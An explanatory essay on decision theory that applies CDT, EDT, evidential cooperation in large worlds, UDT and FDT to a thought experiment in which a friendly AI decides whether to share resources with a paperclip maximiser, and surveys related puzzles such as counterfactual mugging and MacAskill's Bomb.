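A CDT agent might still cooperate if it can't be sure that the coin really landed heads. Suppose Omega, in Newcomb's problem, makes its forecast by simulating the agent. The simulated agent sees the same two boxes, so an agent looking at the boxes can't tell whether it is the simulated one. Taking one box causes Omega to put in the million if the agent is simulated, and costs $1,000 if it is real. At even odds, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, provided the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings.

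Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. In their setting, an agent chooses a policy, which may be randomised, and the world contains "dependants" such as copies, predictors and similar agents. A dependence function gives each dependant's policy for every policy the agent might choose. They look for beliefs about which position the agent occupies under which a CDT agent following the policy with the highest *ex ante* expected utility would not want to deviate.

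The argument starts from a rule called Generalised Thirding, which makes the probability of being in a position proportional to the number of times that position is expected to occur. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails, and the rule gives each a probability of one third. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real, so on average it is about $333,000 better than two-boxing.

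For dependants that don't run simulations, they propose Generalised Generalised Thirding. If the agent's policy shifts slightly towards some action, a dependant's policy may shift as well, and the dependant gets a weight ρ that reflects how strongly it responds. Let N(*s*) be the expected number of times that position *s* occurs, and ρ(*s*) the weight of the dependant acting there. The agent's probability of being in position *s* is then

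ρ(*s*) · N(*s*) / Σ ρ(*s*′) · N(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all positions *s*′. A second quantity specifies how the agent's act would change what that dependant does.

They prove that if the dependence functions are differentiable, a CDT agent with these beliefs is content with a policy exactly when the rate of change of *ex ante* expected utility is zero or negative as the policy starts to shift towards any action. The best policy always passes this test, but bad ones can pass too, because the rate of change can also be zero at a minimum. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one twin has to decide twice and imitates the other imperfectly. The agent is content to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is optimal, but also with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy available, or with probability 0.

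The method can fail when a dependant's behaviour changes abruptly. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if it foresaw any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that is sure it will abstain concludes that the wine is safe, and then prefers to drink it. The failure occurs under every assignment of probabilities that gives some weight to every exact copy that might exist and none to positions that can't occur.

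The results also hold only if the agent and its copies randomise independently. Suppose the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates a copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box the copy doesn't take, or in a random box if the copy takes neither. If the agent and the copy always choose alike, any box the agent takes is empty, so it should decline. But an agent that expects to decline thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it would rather take one.

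### When the counterpart only reasons

To apply the method to Alice's coin, suppose the paperclip maximiser would share with whatever probability it predicts that the friendly AI would share. Heads and tails are equally likely, and the simplest choice is to give each AI a weight of 1. The friendly AI then gives a probability of one half to being the real decision-maker on heads, where sharing loses humans 0.37, and one half to being a prediction inside the paperclip maximiser on tails, where sharing gains them 0.63. The average gain is 0.13, so the friendly AI shares. It does so even after seeing heads, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately let agents give weight to positions where their observations would be different. They note that otherwise twins with differently coloured shoes might fail to cooperate.

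If the paperclip maximiser would run a full simulation of the friendly AI, including the news that the coin landed heads, this is a sensible thing to believe. The friendly AI would see the same thing in the simulation as in reality, so seeing heads wouldn't prove that the coin landed heads. But Omega rewards one-boxers by stipulation, while a paperclip maximiser that follows CDT needs a reason of its own to share after running the simulation. It would have one if it suspected that it was itself in a simulation run by the friendly AI. Each would then be simulating an agent that is simulating it, and so on without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a program that avoids this regress: it cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. (David Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an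 unaligned AI into sparing your life* has humans run the simulations.)

If the paperclip maximiser would only read the friendly AI's code and reason about it, nothing would experience seeing heads when the coin lands tails. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because only behaviour or function matters. *notes on can you control the past* makes the stronger claim that reasoning accurately about what a decision algorithm will do already instantiates it in the relevant sense. The theorem holds either way, as long as the paperclip maximiser's behaviour depends smoothly on the friendly AI's. It wouldn't cover a paperclip maximiser that shares only if it can prove that the friendly AI is certain to share, because its behaviour would jump from never sharing to always sharing.

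Even in the smooth case, these probabilities are hard to accept as beliefs about where the AI is, because many sets of weights fit the same dependence function. Doubling the paperclip maximiser's weight and halving the effect of the friendly AI's act there raises the probability of being inside a prediction from one half to two thirds, without changing what the AI should do. If the simulations were literal, one could at least count them. The weights also come from a dependence function that already makes the counterpart's policy vary with the agent's own, and defenders of CDT think this kind of dependence shouldn't affect the choice unless it is causal. They can accept the mathematics and still say that an AI which nobody simulates should believe the coin landed heads and keep everything.

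## What does evidential decision theory say, and does it matter if the counterpart exists elsewhere?

A friendly AI that follows EDT also keeps the whole universe for humans, even though it accepts the link between the two AIs that CDT ignores. Its decision to share would be evidence that the paperclip maximiser would have shared too. But in Linsefors' problem, no paperclip maximiser ever runs if the coin lands heads, as it did here, so this evidence gives the friendly AI no reason to share. The same evidence would be excellent news if a paperclip maximiser were running somewhere and could spare a city for humans.

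Given heads, sharing is therefore worth 0.63 to humans and taking everything is worth 1. Tails has a probability of zero in both sums, so the evidence about the paperclip maximiser doesn't change either value. When the other player was an existing copy, the same kind of evidence was enough for EDT to recommend cooperating.

An EDT agent that didn't know how the coin had landed would share. It would expect 0.63 from sharing, since its counterpart would share too, and 0.50 from taking everything. But it's hard to see how the friendly AI could hear about the toss and not know the result. It could work out which file Alice started just by noticing that it wants humans to flourish.

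Some defenders of EDT think refusing is correct. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that an agent should ask how likely the actual world is to be a heads world or a tails world, and then what it can infer from its decision about others in that world. The world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", so DiGiovanni sees no reason to act for its sake.

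### A counterpart that exists somewhere else

Now suppose the universe is large enough to contain many Alices, each with the same two files and a fair coin, too far apart to affect one another. The friendly AI still knows that its own Alice's coin landed heads. But about half of the other coins landed tails, so there are about as many paperclip maximisers as friendly AIs, all using the same decision procedure. Suppose also that the friendly AI cares about humans wherever they live. One commenter under *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* thought the answer would depend on whether parallel universes really exist and how much the AI values human flourishing in them.

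If the friendly AI shares, it learns that the other AIs share too, so humans get 40% of every region. If it takes everything, it learns that the others do the same, so humans get everything in half the regions and nothing in the rest.

| What the friendly AI knows | Value to humans if it shares | Value to humans if it takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet how the coin landed | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Heads, and there are no other Alices | 0.63 | 1 |
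| Heads here, tails in half of many other regions | 0.63 per region | 0.50 per region |

EDT now recommends sharing. The paperclip maximisers reach the same conclusion, because sharing gives them 0.60 per region and taking everything gives them 0.50. An AI that cared only about its own region would still keep all of it.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, makes the same distinction. His claim that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late" applies to deals with agents that never exist. If the other worlds exist and we care about what happens in them, he agrees that we would want such deals, but calls this "just classical acausal trade". Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of the other. He sees no philosophical difference between trading with another possible world, if such worlds are real, and trading with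 a part of our own world that we can never reach.

Alice's own toss no longer matters much in the large universe. The friendly AI would have the same reason to make paperclips if Alice had started it without tossing a coin, as long as enough paperclip maximisers elsewhere reason the way it does. If nearly all the distant AIs were friendly, it would have little reason to make any, even if its own coin had nearly landed tails.

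A large universe can also remove the gain from the deal. The table applies the square root to each region separately and then averages. If humans instead have diminishing returns to their total share across all *N* regions, taking everything gives them √(0.5*N*) and sharing gives them only √(0.4*N*). They are already certain to get about half of the total, so the deal doesn't reduce their risk. EDT therefore favours the 40/60 deal only if the friendly AI cares about distant humans and prefers having some humans in every region to having twice as many in half of them.

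### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The general version of this idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply C or D without consulting the others. Replying C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and replying D adds $5 to one's own. Hofstadter also tells them in the letter that he chose them because they think alike about such problems.

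Choosing D earns a player $5 more than choosing C, whatever the others do. But if all twenty choose D, each gets $5, and if all choose C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds superrationality. The participants don't have to be exact copies. An EDT agent gives up $5 by choosing C and gains $2 for each extra person who also chooses it, so C is worthwhile if choosing it raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points.

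People on Earth usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide, so Oesterheld doesn't expect superrationality to change much here. He thinks it matters for cooperation with agents elsewhere in a very large universe, some of whom probably think about such problems as we do but want other things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and live where very little of it remains. You can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with broader values. Far away, someone who reasons as you do but cares mostly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If you help with what she values, that is evidence that she helps with what you value.

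Unlike in ordinary trade, the agents you help don't have to be able to repay you. Oesterheld argues that you should benefit even superrational agents who can't benefit you, since your choice may also be correlated with the choices of others who can. He concludes that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that each gains equally from the compromise.

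### Treutlein's model

Oesterheld's argument doesn't determine how much anyone gains or which compromise they would choose. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) models this cooperation as a bargaining problem between *n* players who live in separate universes. Each player has a type, consisting of its values and circumstances. All players start with the same prior over types, learn their own type, then update their beliefs about everyone else's. Treutlein assumes that only a player's type matters, not where it lives, and that a player's total utility is the sum of what each player produces for it. The second assumption excludes values with diminishing returns across the whole universe, like the √(0.4*N*) case above. He also assumes finitely many players, though he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

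A player of type *t* then has an expected utility of

u(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) · Σ p(*t*′ | *t*) · u(*t*′, *t*)

Here u(*t*′, *t*) is the utility that a player of type *t*′ produces for players of type *t*, p(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t*′, and the sum runs over all types. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters, because almost everything a player cares about depends on what the others do.

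One of Treutlein's examples shows why numbers matter. Players are of two types, and any other player is equally likely to be either. A player that cooperates produces 2 for its own type and 2 for the other, while a selfish player produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose everybody acts alike, so a player that cooperates learns that all the others do.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent is selfish |
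|---|---|---|
| **One other player** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 |
| **Ten other players** | 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 | 3 + 10 × ½ × 3 = 18 |

With one other player, EDT recommends selfishness even though the correlation is perfect. The agent is certain to lose 1 by cooperating, while the other player has only an even chance of being the type whose cooperation helps it. Each other player adds an expected gain of 0.5, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff once there are at least three others.

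Treutlein defines a stable outcome by extending Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their acts are correlated, and given those beliefs, every act that a player performs has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as pure selfishness can be a dependency equilibrium. Pure selfishness is also a dependency equilibrium, and essentially the only one if the players' acts are independent. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with EDT reasoning, but not that EDT agents will cooperate. Whether they do depends on what each believes about the others' acts given its own, which the model takes as an input.

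Treutlein agrees with Oesterheld that an efficient compromise requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. But he argues against setting the weights by a standard rescaling, such as giving all the utility functions the same variance, because this can leave a player worse off than with no compromise. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution is a plausible point for distant agents to converge on, though it isn't always stable. In one of his three-player examples, it gives two players about 4.3 each, when they could get 5 each by helping only each other.

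The gains also shrink quickly if each type thinks that most other players are like itself. With square-root returns, compromise leaves both types 41% better off than selfishness if each thinks that half of the other players are unlike it, but only about 5% better off if each thinks that a quarter are. Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease", because the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability. The gains shrink less with logarithmic returns. With a billion units of resources, Treutlein's formula gives gains of 93% and 30% in the same two cases.

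### How strong must the correlation be?

ECL can work even if distant agents are so unlike us that our choices are only weak evidence about theirs, which is a common worry. Weak correlation isn't a problem in itself if there are enough agents. In Treutlein's example, an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each other player cooperates by just a tenth of a percentage point, whatever that player's type. Cooperating is still worthwhile if there are more than 2,000 others.

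A bigger problem arises if the agent is more strongly correlated with its own type than with the other. Suppose that all players of the agent's type do whatever it does. The agent loses 1 for each player of its own type that cooperates and gains 2 for each extra cooperator of the other type. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other type cooperates by more than 50 percentage points, however many players there are.

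DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, expects correlations to be lopsided in this way. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. Oesterheld answers that how well an agent reasons is independent of what it wants, so agents with different values can still decide alike. This holds for Alice's two AIs by stipulation, since their files differ only in their goals, but even they might come to think differently after years of pursuing different things. We would need evidence that it holds for humans and aliens.

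Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, raises a different doubt, about whether correlation is the right kind of reason. Neal argues that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could use statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages and school grades to become accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but that it is rational to take both boxes against such a predictor. He recommends taking one box only when prediction is near-perfect, because he thinks that would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and you might be the simulation.

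On Neal's view, a stronger correlation helps only if it comes with some chance that you are the one being simulated. A friendly AI knows from its own goals that it isn't one of the distant paperclip maximisers, so unless they are simulating it, it seems to have no reason to share, even in a large universe. Neal also thinks that cooperating in the usual prisoner's dilemma is a mistake. But his realistic cases are less convincing against Alice's AIs. A person who takes one box may well be an exception to a pattern in school grades, but a program can't be an exception to what the same program does elsewhere with equivalent inputs. The dispute is then over whether inputs that include different goals are equivalent.

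### What do distant agents want?

Alice's friendly AI can read the other file, so it knows exactly what its counterpart values. Most distant agents would be harder to help because we know less about their values. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about those values by studying how evolution and culture shape what intelligent beings care about. In the meantime, he recommends promoting things that many value systems would probably approve of, such as moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation. He also recommends ensuring that our descendants, who will be better placed to work out the details, engage in superrational cooperation.

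This may not be enough if values vary too widely. In another post in the *Acausal trade* (2017) series, Armstrong suggests that there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and has distinct enough wants. Treutlein's simplification for large *n* can also fail. If there are as many types as players, an agent may expect only a handful of others of any given type, and the example with one other player shows what can happen in that case.

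The friendly AI also has less reason to single out paperclips. If it cooperates with every distant agent that reasons as it does, paperclip maximisers are one group among many. It might have reason to spend only a small fraction of its resources on paperclips, or none, if other groups value the same resources more.

### Should the AI update on its own existence and values?

In a large universe, the gain from cooperating can depend heavily on what the friendly AI infers from its own goals. Suppose every Alice's coin has the same unknown bias, which is equally likely to be 90% heads or 90% tails. Before considering its own goals, the AI expects half of the others to be paperclip maximisers. But a random AI is nine times as likely to be friendly if the coins favour heads. If the AI treats its own goals as evidence, it therefore assigns 90% probability to a heads bias and expects only 18% of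 the others to be paperclip maximisers. In Treutlein's square-root model, this cuts the gain from 41% to about 2%, because each type now thinks it is in the majority.

Philosophers disagree about whether to update like this. Under the self-indication assumption, you favour a world in proportion to the number of observers there who have your evidence. Under a broad version of the self-sampling assumption, you use the proportion of all observers there who have it. Both give the 18% figure here. Under a minimal version, you only rule out worlds in which nobody has your evidence. Some AIs are friendly whichever way the coins are biased, so the figure stays at 50%.

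DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with either of the first two rules. The best-known objection is that an agent who does so will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose scientists put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once on heads and twice on tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. On Sunday she is offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she gives tails a probability of two thirds when she wakes. As an EDT agent, she also reasons that if she takes the bet now, she takes it on both awakenings if the coin landed tails, for a total win of $10. Her expected gain is ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = $0. If a few cents are added to make each bet attractive, she takes the bets on Sunday and on waking, and loses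 about $5 whichever way the coin landed.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, EDT would tell her not to take both bets. If she can't, then once she is awake the second bet is good by her own judgment, and it doesn't matter how the two bets together looked on Sunday. He says the same of an agent that is "born into" a problem without a chance to commit, which is the friendly AI's position.

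Another objection, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies particularly to large universes. In one example, many copies of an agent each ask their own calculator whether a mathematical statement is true. Each calculator is 99% reliable, and the agent starts out 50% confident that the statement is true. When its calculator displays "true", it becomes 99% confident and considers betting on the statement. It reasons that if the statement is true, 99% of its copies are seeing this answer and will win the bet, and if it is false, only 1% are seeing it and will lose. Counting the copies' gains and losses as well as its own, it would risk $999 to win $1. Christiano thinks this counts the same evidence twice. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong in principle with considering both how likely a world is and how many agents in it decide as you do. He also finds it odd to choose a rule for forming beliefs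 based on one's decision theory or on whether one cares about one's copies.

One commenter on DiGiovanni's post found it strange that updating would be correct if hardly any agents end up doing it. The commenter argued that agents that expect their future selves to act against their present aims would benefit from making themselves updateless, so most later agents would descend from ones that had. DiGiovanni replied that no predecessor had bound him in this way, so he has no reason to act as if one had.

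None of these rules would make an EDT agent cooperate in Linsefors' original problem. If only one Alice ever tosses a coin, a tails world contains nobody who sees heads, so even the minimal rule excludes that world. The friendly AI could give tails weight only by choosing as if it had never learned the result.

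## Why does updateless decision theory pay for an outcome that did not happen?

UDT tells an agent to choose as if it had never learned how the coin landed. This is easiest to see with a single agent who wants only money. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a reliable predictor who never lies, tells you that she has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so she asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet her again. Should you pay?

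Paying gets you nothing now, but before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Nesov rules out two easy ways of justifying the payment. The coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel universes, so you can't justify paying for the sake of a copy of you who saw heads in one of them. You also first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you can't have signed a contract before the toss to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. With such a contract, even a CDT agent would pay, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000.

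The idea may be older than Nesov's post. A commenter on the post says that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 on someone named Korff, who had described the same sort of bet and looked into a version for algorithms.

The friendly AI's position after heads is much like yours after tails. It has to give something up for a benefit that only the other result could have brought. (In its case the benefit would have come from an agent with different values, which raises further problems.)

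### Ranking the policies

A UDT agent first lists its policies. It has a choice to make only if Omega asks for money, so there are two: pay or refuse. It then works out what would happen under each policy on heads and on tails, letting Omega's prediction vary with the policy, and averages the results using the prior probabilities of heads and tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
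| **Pay if asked** | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| **Refuse if asked** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

"Pay if asked" has the higher average. Omega has asked, so the agent pays.

CDT and EDT agents choose knowing that the coin landed tails. For a CDT agent, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. For an EDT agent, paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but it assigns heads a probability of zero, so this evidence gives it no reason to pay. Neither agent would pay even a cent. A UDT agent that values every dollar equally would pay any amount below $10,000.

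Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If her forecasts are right with probability *q*, the policy of paying is worth ½ × *q* × $10,000 − ½ × $100, and the policy of refusing is worth ½ × (1 − *q*) × $10,000. Paying is better whenever *q* is above 50.5%.

The agent need not be in any doubt about the coin. Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) objects that an agent judging by its prior would ignore what it has learned. Suppose you initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Maximising expected utility by the prior seems to mean ordering avocado. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replied that the agent is ranking policies, as it does with Dai's urn. If the prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, "always order avocado" would get you the better sandwich 70% of the time, while "order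 whichever you turn out to like" would always get it, so the UDT agent follows the second policy and orders hummus.

An agent that ranks policies doesn't always pay. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called XOR blackmail, in which you fear that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to you asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if you have no termites and will pay, or if you have termites and won't. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. A UDT agent refuses, because termites are equally likely under either policy and the policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 whenever the house has none. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites.

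### Does functional decision theory pay too?

Most of the philosophical criticism of this kind of reasoning concerns FDT, so it matters whether FDT gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss counterfactual mugging in their paper, but the answer follows from their formula. An FDT agent chooses the action *a* with the largest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its average. P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of algorithms. FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of the agent's decision procedure after the agent observes *x*.

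An FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which output it is choosing, whereas a CDT agent would revise its probabilities to fit *x*. In the mugging, the FDT agent is choosing its output after hearing "tails, please pay $100". If that output is "pay", the agent loses $100 on tails and Omega predicts payment on heads. The expected value is again $4,950, so an FDT agent pays.

The paper works through a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will take only that one. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that taking one box is worth about $990,000 and taking both about $11,000, so their agent leaves $1,000 behind while looking at the million. (One formula in this passage appears to condition on seeing the full box. If FDT really worked that way, the agent would take both boxes,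 and it would also refuse Omega. But the figures they derive include cases in which the box is empty.)

In a footnote, they say they actually prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as UDT does, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term, left vague partly on purpose, and UDT as a more concrete illustration of the same ideas.

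An FDT agent pays only if Omega's prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure would output, rather than merely correlating with it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares this to predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. You and the calculator agree because you both compute the same sum. MacAskill points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might instead use people's nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English both. An FDT agent would then take both boxes. It would also keep its $100 if Omega had based her prediction only on its nationality.

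### Acting on a commitment you never made

Nearly everyone agrees that if you heard about Omega's game before the coin toss, you should bind yourself to pay if you could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had committed to it. You then get the benefits of a commitment without having to foresee the situation or pay to make the commitment binding.

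Their best example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay once they are safe. The driver can usually tell that they won't pay, so she leaves them to die.

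The hitchhiker case is a strong argument for paying, but the mugging differs in who gets asked to pay. Almost everyone who reaches the city is a payer, and they are alive because of it. Omega, however, asks everyone who gets tails for $100, whether or not they will pay, and the refusers end up $100 richer than the payers. Once you have heard "tails", you are therefore better off if you are a refuser.

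One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to make paying more intuitive with a lottery story. The organisers bring the last two tickets to your house, and one is worth $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on one for you. It loses, and Bob wants his money back. Most people would feel they owe it to him. But other commenters pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you would never have repaid him. Without those features, it is less clear that you would owe him anything.

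Another commenter argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you should pay when the time comes. But you wanted to be that sort of person because of the $10,000, and you now know you won't get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. Supporters of UDT often call this reflective consistency, meaning that an agent following the theory would not choose to switch to another. CDT and EDT lack it because an agent following either would rewrite itself to pay if it expected to meet Omega next week.

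Such an agent would also pay to stay ignorant. If Omega lets it accept or reject the whole deal before she reveals how the coin landed, it accepts and expects to gain $4,950. If she reveals the coin first, it will refuse to pay on tails, so it expects to gain nothing. The agent would give up almost $4,950 to stop her from telling it before it decides. That is odd, since it seems that an agent could ignore any information it doesn't want.

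These are good reasons for an agent to start following something like UDT before it meets Omega, but they don't show that it should pay an Omega who has already announced tails. An agent that judges by what it now knows would rewrite itself to pay every later Omega while still refusing this one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept such inconsistency over time as rational. An EDT agent can endorse its own theory if it judges each future choice by the evidence it will have when it makes that choice. Reflective consistency favours UDT only if the agent should judge future choices by its present beliefs, and after the toss it already believes that the coin landed tails.

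### What if both sides of the coin pay?

Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently proposed a symmetric version, often called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. She gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay either way gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse either way gets nothing.

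In the symmetric version, the payer actually ends up richer, which removes the most awkward feature of the original. This version is therefore a strong objection to the view that it never matters what you would have done if you had seen something else.

But an agent doesn't have to be updateless to pay in the symmetric version. If it hears "heads" and pays, that is evidence that it would also have paid on tails, which is what Omega rewards in the actual world. An EDT agent will pay if doing so raises the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $10,000 is $100. The link isn't automatic, because the agent would hear something different on tails, but "heads" and "tails" are only labels in this game and it is hard to see why they would make a difference. A CDT agent refuses, because its payment doesn't cause Omega's prediction. The symmetric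 version is therefore much like Newcomb's problem, and counts against CDT more than against updating. An agent can consistently pay in this version and refuse in Nesov's.

Alice's coin resembles Nesov's version, since humans get nothing back on heads.

### Paying when you know it won't help

MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows the state of the world and exactly what it will get from each action should choose the action that gets it the most. After tails, an agent loses $100 if it pays Omega and nothing if it refuses, so paying violates the principle.

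In his own example, called Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty but costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else.

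An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking the left-hand box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. Taking the left-hand box is therefore better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation here is less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

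A commenter pointed out that MacAskill says the predictor simulated you, but not whether the simulated you saw a bomb. If it didn't, your choice on seeing a bomb had no influence on her prediction, and UDT also recommends going right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having Omega predict what you would do on seeing the bomb. It still argues that you should have committed yourself to going left.

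Demski's defence is that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. The story of the bomb includes a predictor and an error rate, so he thinks it is fair to judge an agent by how well it does across all the outcomes these make possible. On this view, someone who burns has made an excellent bet and been extraordinarily unlucky. His opponents reply that knowing how the bomb got there gives the agent no reason to set it off.

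The mugging is in one respect a harder case for UDT than Bomb, because people who would pay Omega lose the toss half the time, while people who would go left in Bomb hardly ever see a bomb. The loss in Nesov's version is small, but commenters soon made it larger. In one commenter's version, Omega would have revealed how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails and Omega wants you to murder fifteen people. Another commenter replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to be facing such a choice. That is sensible advice for anyone who seems to meet Omega, but it leaves open what to do if Omega is real.

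An agent, even one that follows CDT, might also pay because it could be inside Omega's simulation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulated person wouldn't care how much money the real one gets.

### A predictor who rewards refusers

The case for paying also depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed another predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing. She predicts whether you would have paid Omega $100 if asked, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused.

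Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise contains Omega, who will toss her coin. Your expected gain is (1 − *p*) × $4,950 if your policy is to pay Omega and *p* × $10,000 if it is to refuse. Paying is better only if *p* is less than 4,950/14,950, or about 33%, so a UDT agent refuses if the two predictors are equally likely. (A commenter calculated a threshold of 9/29, or about 31%, with Omega charging $1,000.)

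The UDT agent refuses to pay even after the box has opened and Omega has stepped out. An agent that updates would disregard No-mega at that point, but a UDT agent still counts the money she would have given it. UDT therefore recommends paying Omega only if the agent's prior gives enough weight to predictors who reward payers.

Nesov replied that you don't need to commit to giving money to anyone who asks, only to paying in exactly the situation he described. That doesn't help if No-mega rewards people for refusing in exactly that situation. Another commenter suggested that for every No-mega there might be an equally likely being who does the reverse, so that their effects cancel out. The choice would then depend only on Omega's offer, but nobody in the discussion explained why the two beings should be equally likely.

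Yudkowsky and Soares might call No-mega unfair. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and No-mega rewards people for what they would do in a different one. But the box contains both predictors, so it could count as a single dilemma in which refusing is sometimes best. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For instance, FDT agents always lose a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would, though the game responds only to behaviour.

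There is also a question of how much the prior should already include. If a programmer knew that the coin had landed tails and put this into an agent's prior, the agent would refuse Omega and still be following UDT. For Alice's files, the natural choice is the prior from before her toss, when both files were sitting on her computer. (It is less obvious where to draw the line when a mathematical fact plays the part of the coin.)

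### Is success on average the right test?

If a thousand people who would pay and a thousand who would refuse all meet Omega, about 500 of the payers win $10,000 and the other 500 lose $100, so the payers average $4,950. The refusers all get nothing. But among the people who see tails, the refusers do better. As in Newcomb's problem, defenders of paying and defenders of refusing accept the same figures but disagree about which comparison matters.

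In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that a theory should give good results in each decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it. He calls it "insane" to refuse to pay a blackmailer one dollar to keep a ruinous secret, even if people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. In a later comment, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and says he can't prove his test is the better one.

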